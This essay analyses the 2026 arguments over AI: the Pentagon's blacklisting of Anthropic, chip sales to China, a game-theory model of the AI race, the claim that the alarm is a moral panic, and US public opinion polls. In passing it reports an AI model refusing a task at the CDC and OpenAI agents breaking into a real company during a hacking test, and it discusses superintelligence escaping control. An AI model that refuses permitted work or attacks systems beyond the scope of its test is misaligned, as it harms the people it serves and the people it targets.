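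A month later, an appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion, by 2–1, about a parallel designation under another law. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found Hegseth's decision reasonable, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin had found that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. A model can still refuse a task, as Claude's commercial version did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But this worry is about reliability, and the Pentagon could have it about a patriotic supplier too.

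### Who is helping China?

In the argument over selling AI chips to China, each side has accused the other of disloyalty. Huang said on a podcast in 2025 that "China hawk" was a "badge of shame" and that such people were not "patriotic". A Washington Examiner columnist replied in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang should put the nation first*. Bannon said Huang should be arrested as an agent of Chinese influence, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2025).

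That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia sellout to China threatens US national security* accused him of trading long-term safety for "short-term private profit". Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Five weeks later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of betrayal.

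Congress then took up the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would let it block such exports. Laura Loomer, a pro-Trump activist, called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", according to the radio station WHBL. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post claiming that Amodei had hired former Biden staffers to push the issue. Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman who supported the bill, blamed the attacks on influencers acting "at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists". Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that a House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2.

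Most people on both sides say they want America to stay ahead, but they disagree about whether exports help. Supporters of chip sales to China think the sales keep China dependent on American technology, while opponents think China needs better chips to catch up. In May 2026 Semafor reported that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, and that Chinese firms were increasingly using chips made at home. That gives some support to doubts that China will stay dependent, but it also suggests that export controls have limited effect.

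### "Negative forces"

In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, reporters asked Trump about it. He blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces" that "shouldn't be bringing it up", and said they were "bringing up things that won't happen". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he did not say who these forces were. Trump accepted that there could be guardrails, but wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails", and said that losing the lead would threaten national security.

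The phrase "negative forces" could mean foreign agents, rival politicians or pessimists in general. Trump may have meant to question the critics' loyalty, but he did not say so. Hegseth, Thiel and Bannon used much harsher language about refusing the military or helping China. The administration's main argument against a slowdown was that the country would lose.

### Why both sides may race

A simple game shows how two countries can end up in a race that neither wants. Each chooses whether to slow down or race, and the invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country.

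| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

The United States does better by racing whatever it expects China to do. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if China slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent's remark describes the right-hand column, and an official in Beijing could say the same about the Americans.

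The result changes if the payoffs do. The next table gives them from one country's point of view.

| Assumption | Both slow | Race alone | Slow alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Do the same as the rival |
| The rival detects cheating halfway through | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Do the same as the rival |
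| Racing may lead to loss of control, and a second racer adds to the risk | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | Slow, whatever the rival does |

Winning the race might be worth less if the loser's nuclear weapons would still deter the winner. Neither country would then gain by breaking an agreement, but each would still race if it expected the other to.

Verification works by shortening the time a cheater spends ahead. If the honest side notices halfway through and starts racing too, the cheater gets 4 for half the period and 1 for the rest. That averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would have got by complying. With these numbers, the cheater gains only if the cheating stays hidden for more than two-thirds of the period. But recursive self-improvement could make even a brief lead decisive, so inspectors would then have to catch a cheat much sooner.

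In the last row, both countries lose 2 if one of them races and 4 if both do, because a superintelligence that escapes control harms everyone. Slowing down is now better even if the rival races. This holds only if a second racer adds to the danger. If the risk were the same with one racer as with two, a country that expected its rival to race would race too, because racing would be worth −1 and staying out −2. The claim that restraint at home does nothing to reduce the danger assumes that a second racer adds no risk, which is doubtful because a close competitor gives each side less time to make its systems safe.

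Governments also act on the risks they believe in. A president who thinks the warnings are about "things that won't happen" will act on the original numbers, even if the real ones are different.

The game leaves out the United States' lead. A country that is ahead can slow down somewhat without losing its lead, and denying chips to its rival may give the leading country more time. So Amodei can consistently want both export controls and a slower pace.

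### Could an agreement be checked?

Bessent's argument is strongest against a pause that America makes alone. People who want an agreement propose that China slow down too. China might accept that offer even if it would not follow an American example.

They also deny that winning an uncontrolled race would serve the nation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". It would hardly matter to Americans that an American company had built a superintelligence if nobody could control it.

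The Cold War offers some hope for verification. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the destruction of missiles. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which would be hard to hide. But the Soviet Union also signed a 1972 ban on biological weapons, which did not require routine inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

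AI is probably somewhere in between. Inspectors could count chips fairly easily, but they would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing, and better algorithms could let a cheating government manage with fewer chips. A serious agreement would therefore need inspectors inside the data centres, and both governments would worry about spying. They might still accept it if they were frightened enough of losing control.

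### One company, two betrayals

In February 2026 Hegseth accused Anthropic of betrayal because it would not let the military use its models without limits. In September Jacob Coxon accused the company of gambling with everyone's lives by building its models so fast, and others took his accusation as evidence that it was betraying humanity. Geoffrey Miller had already accused AI developers of betraying both the nation and humanity.

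Being attacked from both sides does not show that Anthropic has struck the right balance, since it could be wrong both to restrict the Pentagon and to race. But a charge of betrayal depends on which group the accuser has in mind and what that group needs. Hegseth assumed that Americans are safer if the military can use Claude for anything lawful, while Anthropic thought its restrictions protected Americans from surveillance and unreliable weapons. If Anthropic was wrong, it misjudged how to protect the country, which is different from siding against it. The same is true of people who want to slow AI because they think the race endangers Americans.

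Loyalty to the nation and loyalty to humanity also conflict less than the accusations suggest. Bannon wants superintelligence prohibited and Huang arrested for helping China, and these positions are consistent. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill every American, so a patriot has a reason to race only if racing makes the country safer.

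## The views that the alarm is a moral panic or a sales pitch

People who accuse AI builders of betraying humanity and people who think slowing down would betray the nation agree that superintelligence may be coming and would matter enormously. Others think the problem is the alarm. Some see it as a moral panic and blame the journalists, campaigners and politicians who spread it, while others see it as a sales pitch and blame the companies, which they think profit from frightening people.

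### How a moral panic works

In the early 1960s Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups, fought each other at seaside resorts. The fights were real, but the national outcry was much bigger than the damage. The sociologist Stanley Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, used the case to describe a sequence that he thought other scares would follow:

1. People come to see a group, a person or a condition as a threat to society's values and interests.
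2. The mass media present the threat in a simplified and stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions.
4. The authorities devise new controls or, more often, fall back on old ones.
5. The threat disappears, drops out of sight, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

The folk devil is the group cast as the villain. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, explains how newspapers gave Mods and Rockers that role. The papers exaggerated what had happened, predicted worse to come, and used the two names in ways that made the words alone suggest danger. Parliament then toughened a drugs law it was already passing and introduced a law on criminal damage. Cohen did not think the sequence was inevitable, and a panic can stall at any stage.

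In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda offered a checklist instead of a sequence. They thought a moral panic had five features:

- Concern: people worry more than before about what a group is doing, which shows up in polls, news coverage and lobbying.
- Hostility: they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
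- Disproportion: the concern is greater than the actual harm would justify.
- Volatility: the panic erupts suddenly and soon subsides.

Critcher's example is the American alarm over missing children in the 1980s. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy called Adam Walsh in 1981, campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children went missing each year. Congress passed two laws. From 1985 journalists began to attack the inflated claims, and public attention declined. Strangers had abducted some children, so the campaigners had not invented the problem. Cohen wrote in a later introduction to his book that calling something a moral panic means that people have exaggerated how common or serious it is, not that it never happened.

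### Panics about technology

Adam Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) applies the idea of moral panic to new technology. He uses "technopanic" for an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new medium or device. Thierer is a policy analyst who dislikes regulating technology in advance, and he worries mainly that frightened governments will do so on false assumptions.

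In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) tried to explain why these panics keep coming back. One of her examples is radio. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 a paediatrician named Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. She compared them to alcoholics, though many parents today would rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones.

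Orben describes a four-stage "Sisyphean cycle". The public becomes worried about a new technology, usually because children spend a lot of time on it. Politicians take up the worry, sometimes for their own advantage, but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start from scratch. Before they have learned enough to guide policy, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

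This cycle fits worries about children and chatbots much better than it fits fear of superintelligence. People stopped being afraid of the radio partly because they lived with it for years. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with an innovation makes people less likely to believe it corrupts the young, but adds that a truly dangerous one could still appear. Nobody can get used to superintelligence before it exists, and years of using chatbots are weak evidence about a system that can outwit its makers. Orben also does not think that governments should ignore public worries. She complains that slow research delays policies that would make technology more beneficial.

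### Who calls the AI alarm a panic

The charge is more than a decade old. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, and news reports treated it as a prize for Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. After ChatGPT's release, Thierer and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches technology journalism, documented what they considered the most extreme rhetoric. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) called 2023 and the first months of 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI.

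Critics of the alarm argue largely from precedent. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* cites a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers in the early 1970s who thought the planet could not sustain four billion people, half of today's population. The essay concludes that the fear of AI is the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong.

Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) compares warnings about AI with religious prophecies of the end of the world. Both describe a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of suffering and the near destruction of humanity, followed by a saviour and then paradise. In the AI version, the saviour is the researcher who solves alignment. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 failed dates for the apocalypse and thinks the warnings about AI are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties than as a guide to policy.

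The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, treated the uproar over Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 as hysteria. It reported that two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives had answered his post with calls to regulate AI. It complained that Coxon never explained how AI could get from hacking one website to destroying humanity, and pointed out that much critical infrastructure is physically cut off from the internet. It also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years, though there are now more radiologists than ever.

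Much of this is fair. The events of that September followed the first steps of Cohen's sequence quite closely, and most of the coverage left out Evan Hubinger's remark that the risk from existing models was low. But Hinton's mistake is less reassuring than it looks, because he misjudged the job market more than the technology. Machines became very good at reading scans, as he expected, but he was wrong about what radiologists do all day and about how many scans hospitals would order once scans became cheaper.

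### What the label takes for granted

Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the whole concept of moral panic rests on disproportion. To tell whether a reaction is too big, one has to know how big the danger is. Cohen thought researchers could often find out. He imagined a country where about 200 people a year make false asylum claims while newspapers report a flood of them. Anyone can compare the number of claims with the coverage, just as reporters could check the figures for missing children.

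No such count exists for superintelligence. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near Hubinger's 10%, a few marches and some proposed laws are a very mild response, but if it is one in a billion, they are excessive. A critic who calls the alarm a moral panic has therefore already decided that the danger is small, which is what the two sides disagree about. The critic may be right, but would have to show it with evidence about AI, because the history of Mods and Rockers doesn't show what a superintelligence would do.

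The long record of false alarms is more useful because it gives people a reason to start out sceptical, but the record is selective. People call an alarm a technopanic after it has turned out to be false. Doctors who warned about asbestos and chemists who warned about the ozone layer were also alarmed by modern technology, but hardly anyone lists them with the critics of radio drama. If a prophecy of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. We would therefore expect to find a list of 200 failures whether or not the next warning is true.

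Cohen was just as worried about the opposite mistake, because he thought the public and the media often refuse to take mass atrocities seriously. He wrote that his own politics meant encouraging "something like moral panics" about them. He described three ways people avoid facing a problem. They can deny that it happened, accept that it happened but interpret it as something else, or accept all of it and say that it was not really bad. Someone who calls a warning a moral panic may be correcting an exaggeration or may be avoiding a problem in one of these ways.

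### Can powerful executives be folk devils?

Cohen thought a successful moral panic needed a suitable enemy, "a soft target, easily denounced, with little power". He illustrated this with the case of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whom a group of white youths murdered in London in 1993. An official inquiry blamed police racism for the failure to convict anyone. The case had many ingredients of a moral panic but never became one, partly because the police had the power to deny or play down the criticism and several newspapers defended them. Orben likewise notes that moral panics usually concern people who are not the main holders of power, such as children, immigrants or women.

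The heads of frontier labs are very far from being soft targets, and by Cohen's standard they are even less suitable than the police. An angry public cannot treat them as it treated teenagers on scooters, because they run some of the most valuable companies in the world and have lunch with the president. One of them, Elon Musk, also owns the platform on which Coxon's thread spread.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda also thought it important that folk devils appear weak and disorganised. But the media have changed since Cohen's time, which is a reason to hesitate before ruling out the executives as folk devils. Walsh (2020), in *Social media and moral panics*, argues that ordinary users can now start a panic without editors or bishops, and that platforms spread angry posts about outsiders especially well. A panic started by ordinary users can more easily target powerful people. It may also target the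 companies' junior employees, even if it doesn't harm the executives.

Both the executives and the safety campaigners could be Cohen's folk devils, but the campaigners may fit his description better. They have less money and fewer allies in the White House, and their opponents call them "doomers" and accuse them of belonging to a cult.

The AI case is also odd because much of the alarm about AI builders comes from the builders themselves. In Cohen's scheme, the experts who pronounce on the threat are different people from the folk devils who embody it, such as the Mods, but Hubinger was both expert and folk devil.

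Cohen also distinguished moral panics from scares about risk. He did not count the alarm over mad cow disease as a moral panic, because people were mostly afraid of the meat. He thought such a scare would become a moral panic only if people came to see it as mainly about somebody's irresponsibility in taking the risk. So the fear of superintelligence and the anger at its makers should be judged separately. Someone could think the danger is real and still find the hostility towards individual engineers excessive. A person could also be angry with people who believe in the danger and carry on regardless, even while thinking the danger is imaginary, which is close to Cal Newport's view.

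### Fear as an advertisement

Goode and Ben-Yehuda discussed the possibility that an elite deliberately creates a panic about a threat it knows is exaggerated, to distract people from problems it has failed to solve. The sales-pitch view of AI is a version of this theory in which the elite presents its own product as the threat.

Warning that AI could overpower humanity may help companies attract investors, because it also implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful. It sounds like a terrible way to sell anything, and the Daily Wire compares it to Taco Bell launching a burrito by explaining in detail what it will do to your intestines. But James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in Noema magazine in 2025 that investors may pay more attention to the implied power than to the danger. He suggested that a company building "humanity's last invention"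 can persuade the market to overlook its lack of a consistent path to profit. He thinks this helps to explain why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI.

O'Sullivan's *Stop the AI Panic* (RealClearWorld, 2026) calls the warnings "troublingly narcissistic" because they cast AI builders as modern Oppenheimers who alone understand the monster they have made. He argues that this makes the builders indispensable, because if no one else can tame the machine, the public must give them money, time and freedom from interference. He also points to the usual forecast that human-level AI is five to 20 years away, which is soon enough to justify enormous investment today but too distant for anyone to have to answer for it yet.

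The Daily Wire added a third benefit, regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over their regulators and use the rules against competitors. It suspected that Anthropic, having just lost the lead to OpenAI's new model, wanted the government to ban rivals as too dangerous. As evidence, it cited the researcher Parker Thayer, who found that officers of three campaign groups had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

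This evidence is weak. Tallinn was funding work on the dangers of AI years before Anthropic existed, so it is not surprising that groups he supports share Coxon's fears and noticed his thread. The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview shortly before, which shows that the announcement was planned, but not that Anthropic planned it. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated it with anyone. He also accused Anthropic by name of gambling with people's lives, which would be strange in an advertisement for the company.

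O'Sullivan's theory does not require a conspiracy, because companies can hire people who sincerely fear extinction. Those people provide what he calls "moral cover" by making the company look as if it is saving the world. Investors reward the firms that tell the grandest story, and journalists repeat it. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes much the same system, in which research institutes close to the industry supply the speculation and eager media coverage spreads it. On this account, Hubinger could believe everything he wrote and still help the company's sales.

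O'Sullivan's best evidence that money comes first is from OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. People who had joined OpenAI to protect humanity sided with the chief executive against the board whose job was to restrain him. This is good evidence that commercial interests can defeat caution, but it does little to show that the fears were fake, because a company could just as easily push aside people who were right.

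### Harms that already exist

O'Sullivan's most serious argument is that the debate about extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. In Amazon's warehouses, he writes, handheld devices dictate workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, spend their days looking at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. Police forces use facial recognition to identify protesters. Musk's AI company releases nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde into the air of Boxtown, a mostly black, working-class neighbourhood of Memphis. Governments could act on all of these harms now.

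O'Sullivan thinks governments have neglected the harms AI is doing now. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but placed its toughest duties on the developers of very large future models. Britain set up a taskforce concerned mainly with extreme risks. He partly blames effective altruism, whose supporters have funded research on extinction and taken jobs in government. If a small chance of losing all future generations outweighs any harm to people alive today, a warehouse worker's complaint will never take priority.

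These examples do not quite show that one concern crowds out the other. O'Sullivan concedes that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms, and the Act also covers extreme risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the rules for large models but did nothing for warehouse workers. The companies that O'Sullivan criticises would probably prefer no rules of either kind. Some measures, such as outside audits and legal liability, would help with both present harms and extreme risks. Researchers can test by experiment whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, but O'Sullivan offers no such test.

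### Motive and truth

A company can profit from a warning that happens to be correct. In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) say they believe both that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone. Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, who play the danger down, also have at least as much to sell as Dario Amodei, who warns about it, so if a financial interest is grounds for dismissing the warnings, it is also grounds for dismissing the reassurances.

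Many of the people giving the warnings have little or nothing to sell. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and told the BBC in September that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody really knew how to make one. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, although he kept his stake in OpenAI. The companies may have found the fear useful, but O'Sullivan's own history of the idea fits poorly with the sales-pitch view. He traces it to mathematicians writing in the 1950s and 1960s, decades before anybody had a product to promote.

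Newport rejects the forecast because, he says, nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, many key innovations are still missing, and making language models bigger will not supply them. He regards the labs' claim that their models will work out the rest as an old science-fiction device for avoiding technical detail. But the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he believes that they are driven by these ideas and not only by money. He thinks this commitment leaves the labs incapable of reforming themselves, and considers the true believers "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably".

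Newport's confidence about the technology was more convincing a year or two ago. One of his readers objected that the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, in early 2026, and that models had solved it by the autumn. Newport could answer that a puzzle test doesn't represent the real world, and that solving it doesn't prove superintelligence is possible. But O'Sullivan's observation that human-level AI always seems to be a couple of decades away is much less persuasive now that an AI model has solved a Millennium Prize problem.

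The break-in at Hugging Face also weakens one of Grba's arguments. Grba sees no reason to think that software built to pursue a fixed goal would decide by itself to make domination its ultimate purpose. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a hacking test without needing such a purpose. Newport blames OpenAI's recklessness rather than the technology, and says that millions of software developers use similar agents with few problems. That is a reason to blame the company, but the behaviour would still be just as worrying in a more capable system.

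People who discount the alarm draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Thierer and Weiss-Blatt fear that panic will produce bad laws, so they want governments to hold back. O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies with real authority and wants developers to be required to show that their systems are safe before releasing them. Newport has doubts about superintelligence but still wants someone to intervene at the labs that believe in it.

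## What the public fears

Four groups make testable claims about the public: people who accuse AI builders of betrayal, the builders, politicians worried about China, and critics who see a panic. They disagree about what people fear, whether the fear is out of proportion to the danger, and whether framing the issue as betrayal changes minds, policy or the risk of violence. The fears are the easiest of these to measure, because pollsters asked Americans about AI throughout 2026.

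### Seven polls, seven questions

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the exact wording of polls about the pace of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) does the same for polls about whether people welcome AI or worry about it. The table shows seven of the large national polls they cover, all from May to October.

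| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
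| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | What should US companies do about developing powerful AI systems? | Stop or slow down 77%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | Stop or slow down 55%, current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | More concerned 52%, a middle answer 37%, more excited 9% |
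| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 adults | Does AI do more harm or more good? | More harm 39%, equal amounts 52%, more good 9% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Is AI a good or bad thing for society? | "Extremely bad" 17%, "extremely good" 2% |

The wary outnumber the enthusiastic in all seven, but the size of the gap depends partly on whether people can choose a middle answer. Gallup offered one, and more than half took it, leaving 39% worried and 9% hopeful. In March Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, without a middle answer, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The hopeful share was 25 points higher than Gallup's, and the worried share only 16 points higher. The questions differ in other ways, but people in the middle seem to lean slightly towards hope. Pew's ratio of more than five worried Americans to every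 excited one therefore makes opinion look more lopsided than it is.

YouGov also surveys members of an online panel that anyone can join, while the other five polls used random samples. Open panels can produce very inaccurate results. In one that Roser cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found only 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. However, YouGov's two results on the pace of AI fall on either side of AP-NORC's 64%, so its panel does not obviously bias the answers in one direction.

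### Stop, slow down or carry on

Two polls completed in September found that 55% and 77% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. CBS finished its interviews on 18 September, and Quinnipiac finished nine days later.

| Answer | CBS News/YouGov | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Speed up | 7% | 5% |

The 22-point gap between the polls is much too big to be chance. Their margins of error are 2.5 and 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference between them is √(2.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.3 points. Opinion probably didn't move 22 points in nine days either. In May, Economist/YouGov found that 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and in October it found that 71% of registered voters said so.

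That leaves the wording of the questions as a possible explanation. Quinnipiac's first two options were to stop or to slow down developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated". That clause makes a halt temporary and gives a reason for it. It also implies that nobody has evaluated these systems yet, which makes continuing at the current pace sound negligent. CBS gave no reason and set no end date. It also asked about "research and development", which could include work on a cancer drug, while "powerful AI systems" sounds more dangerous. Quinnipiac phoned people and CBS asked them online, which may have made some difference too. To measure the effect of the safety clause alone, a pollster would have to include it for a random half of one sample and omit it for the other half.

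Almost the same share chose "slow down" in both polls, but far fewer of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to carry on and far more wanted to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in its headline that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. With Quinnipiac's wording, nearly a third wanted to stop, at least for a while.

### Futures the builders would call a success

Most pollsters ask about AI as it is or about what could go wrong, but the Blue Rose Research survey of about 2,000 adults that Teslo reported in November 2026 asked about futures in which AI goes well. Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and 65% opposed it. Teslo points out that this is slightly less support than the 23% Pew found for an American takeover of Greenland.

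Most respondents also opposed handing control to AI. The survey found that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, which some people in San Francisco regard as the best realistic outcome. The other 41% would not necessarily accept such a world, since they probably include many who were unsure. A larger majority, 72%, opposed legal rights for AI, which would be a problem for anyone hoping that the public will come to see AIs as worthy successors.

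Teslo also reports that 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing, nearly five times the 12% who told CBS that companies should stop. But the button question had no option to slow down, so it probably attracted people who would have chosen that. In the CBS poll, those who wanted companies to stop or slow down made up 55%, close to the 58% who would push the button. The best evidence of lasting opposition in the survey Teslo reports is that 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, a large minority but smaller than the share who supported a slowdown.

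Blue Rose also tests political messages, and its polling has been criticized by ITIF, the think tank that gave out the Luddite Award. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacked an earlier Blue Rose report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), as a campaign tool for Democrats. Some of the criticism is fair. One question made people choose between helping workers and letting tech companies profit while eliminating jobs. The firm also tested an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

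Blue Rose asked a much plainer question about superintelligence, and 69% of respondents said AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people, while 17% said it would be mostly beneficial. ITIF called the question a science-fiction hypothetical and preferred another result from the same report, in which 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. Both results can be right, because people may be evenly divided about AI in general and still dislike the idea of AI that is cleverer than they are. The even split also disappeared when Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, with 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

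Other pollsters have found similar hostility to superintelligence. The communications firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control of it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, reports that 82% agreed companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it is controllable. The question format may partly explain this higher figure, because the institute asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The statement also set a condition for building such AI, which is easier to accept than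 a ban.

People also dislike the idea of being ruled by much weaker AI systems. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes people as fairly comfortable with AI having a role in decisions, "just not letting it make the final call".

### Superintelligence, jobs, power bills and children

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job. He pictured self-driving trucks running the interstate day and night. But he also mentioned *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said he didn't know how AI would turn out. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) published the interview alongside AP-NORC results suggesting that many people have both worries. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important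 for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers.

AP-NORC let people rate each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between them. "Human control" is also vague. It could mean preventing a superintelligence from taking over, or having a person check a rejected loan application.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Because the question said both "could" and "potentially", even mildly worried people might say they were somewhat concerned, but 38% were very concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

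More people worry that AI will eliminate jobs in general than worry about losing their own. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. Blue Rose found 77% concerned that AI would eliminate entire industries faster than new ones could replace them, but only 56% concerned that AI would cost them or a relative a job within a year. When it asked about losing a job for any reason, without mentioning AI, the figure was still 52%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already reported that workers expected AI to destroy jobs, but not their own.

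People talk about jobs with more feeling than these figures suggest. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open questions aloud. Their answers about losing work were among the most personal in the survey, and the dominant feeling was fear. But the question included an AI executive's forecast that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, so the answers show how people react to that forecast, not what they would bring up on their own.

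In a Fox News poll in April, more voters thought AI hurt privacy than thought it hurt job creation. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% thought it hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, compared with 56% and 21% for job creation. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 64% of its respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year before.

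Power bills rank lower among the public's fears, at least nationally. A Blue Rose survey of 5,008 people in January, published by the campaign group Climate Power (2026), found that people who expected AI to have a bad effect on energy prices outnumbered those who expected a good one by 16 points. For drinking water the margin was nine points. Both are small compared with the 50-point margin by which voters in Fox's poll thought AI hurts privacy. However, Blue Rose ran its survey before opposition to data centres grew in the spring, and a national average can hide a lot of anger in towns where one is proposed.

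Medicine is the main exception to the public's pessimism. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 17% expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years.

Many people also distrust the motives of AI companies. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought the companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace human workers, and 78% thought they wanted more power for themselves. But 71% also thought the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances. In September, Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% did not have much. Such distrust probably makes a charge of betrayal easier to believe, but thinking that companies want power is very different from thinking that they have sided against humanity.

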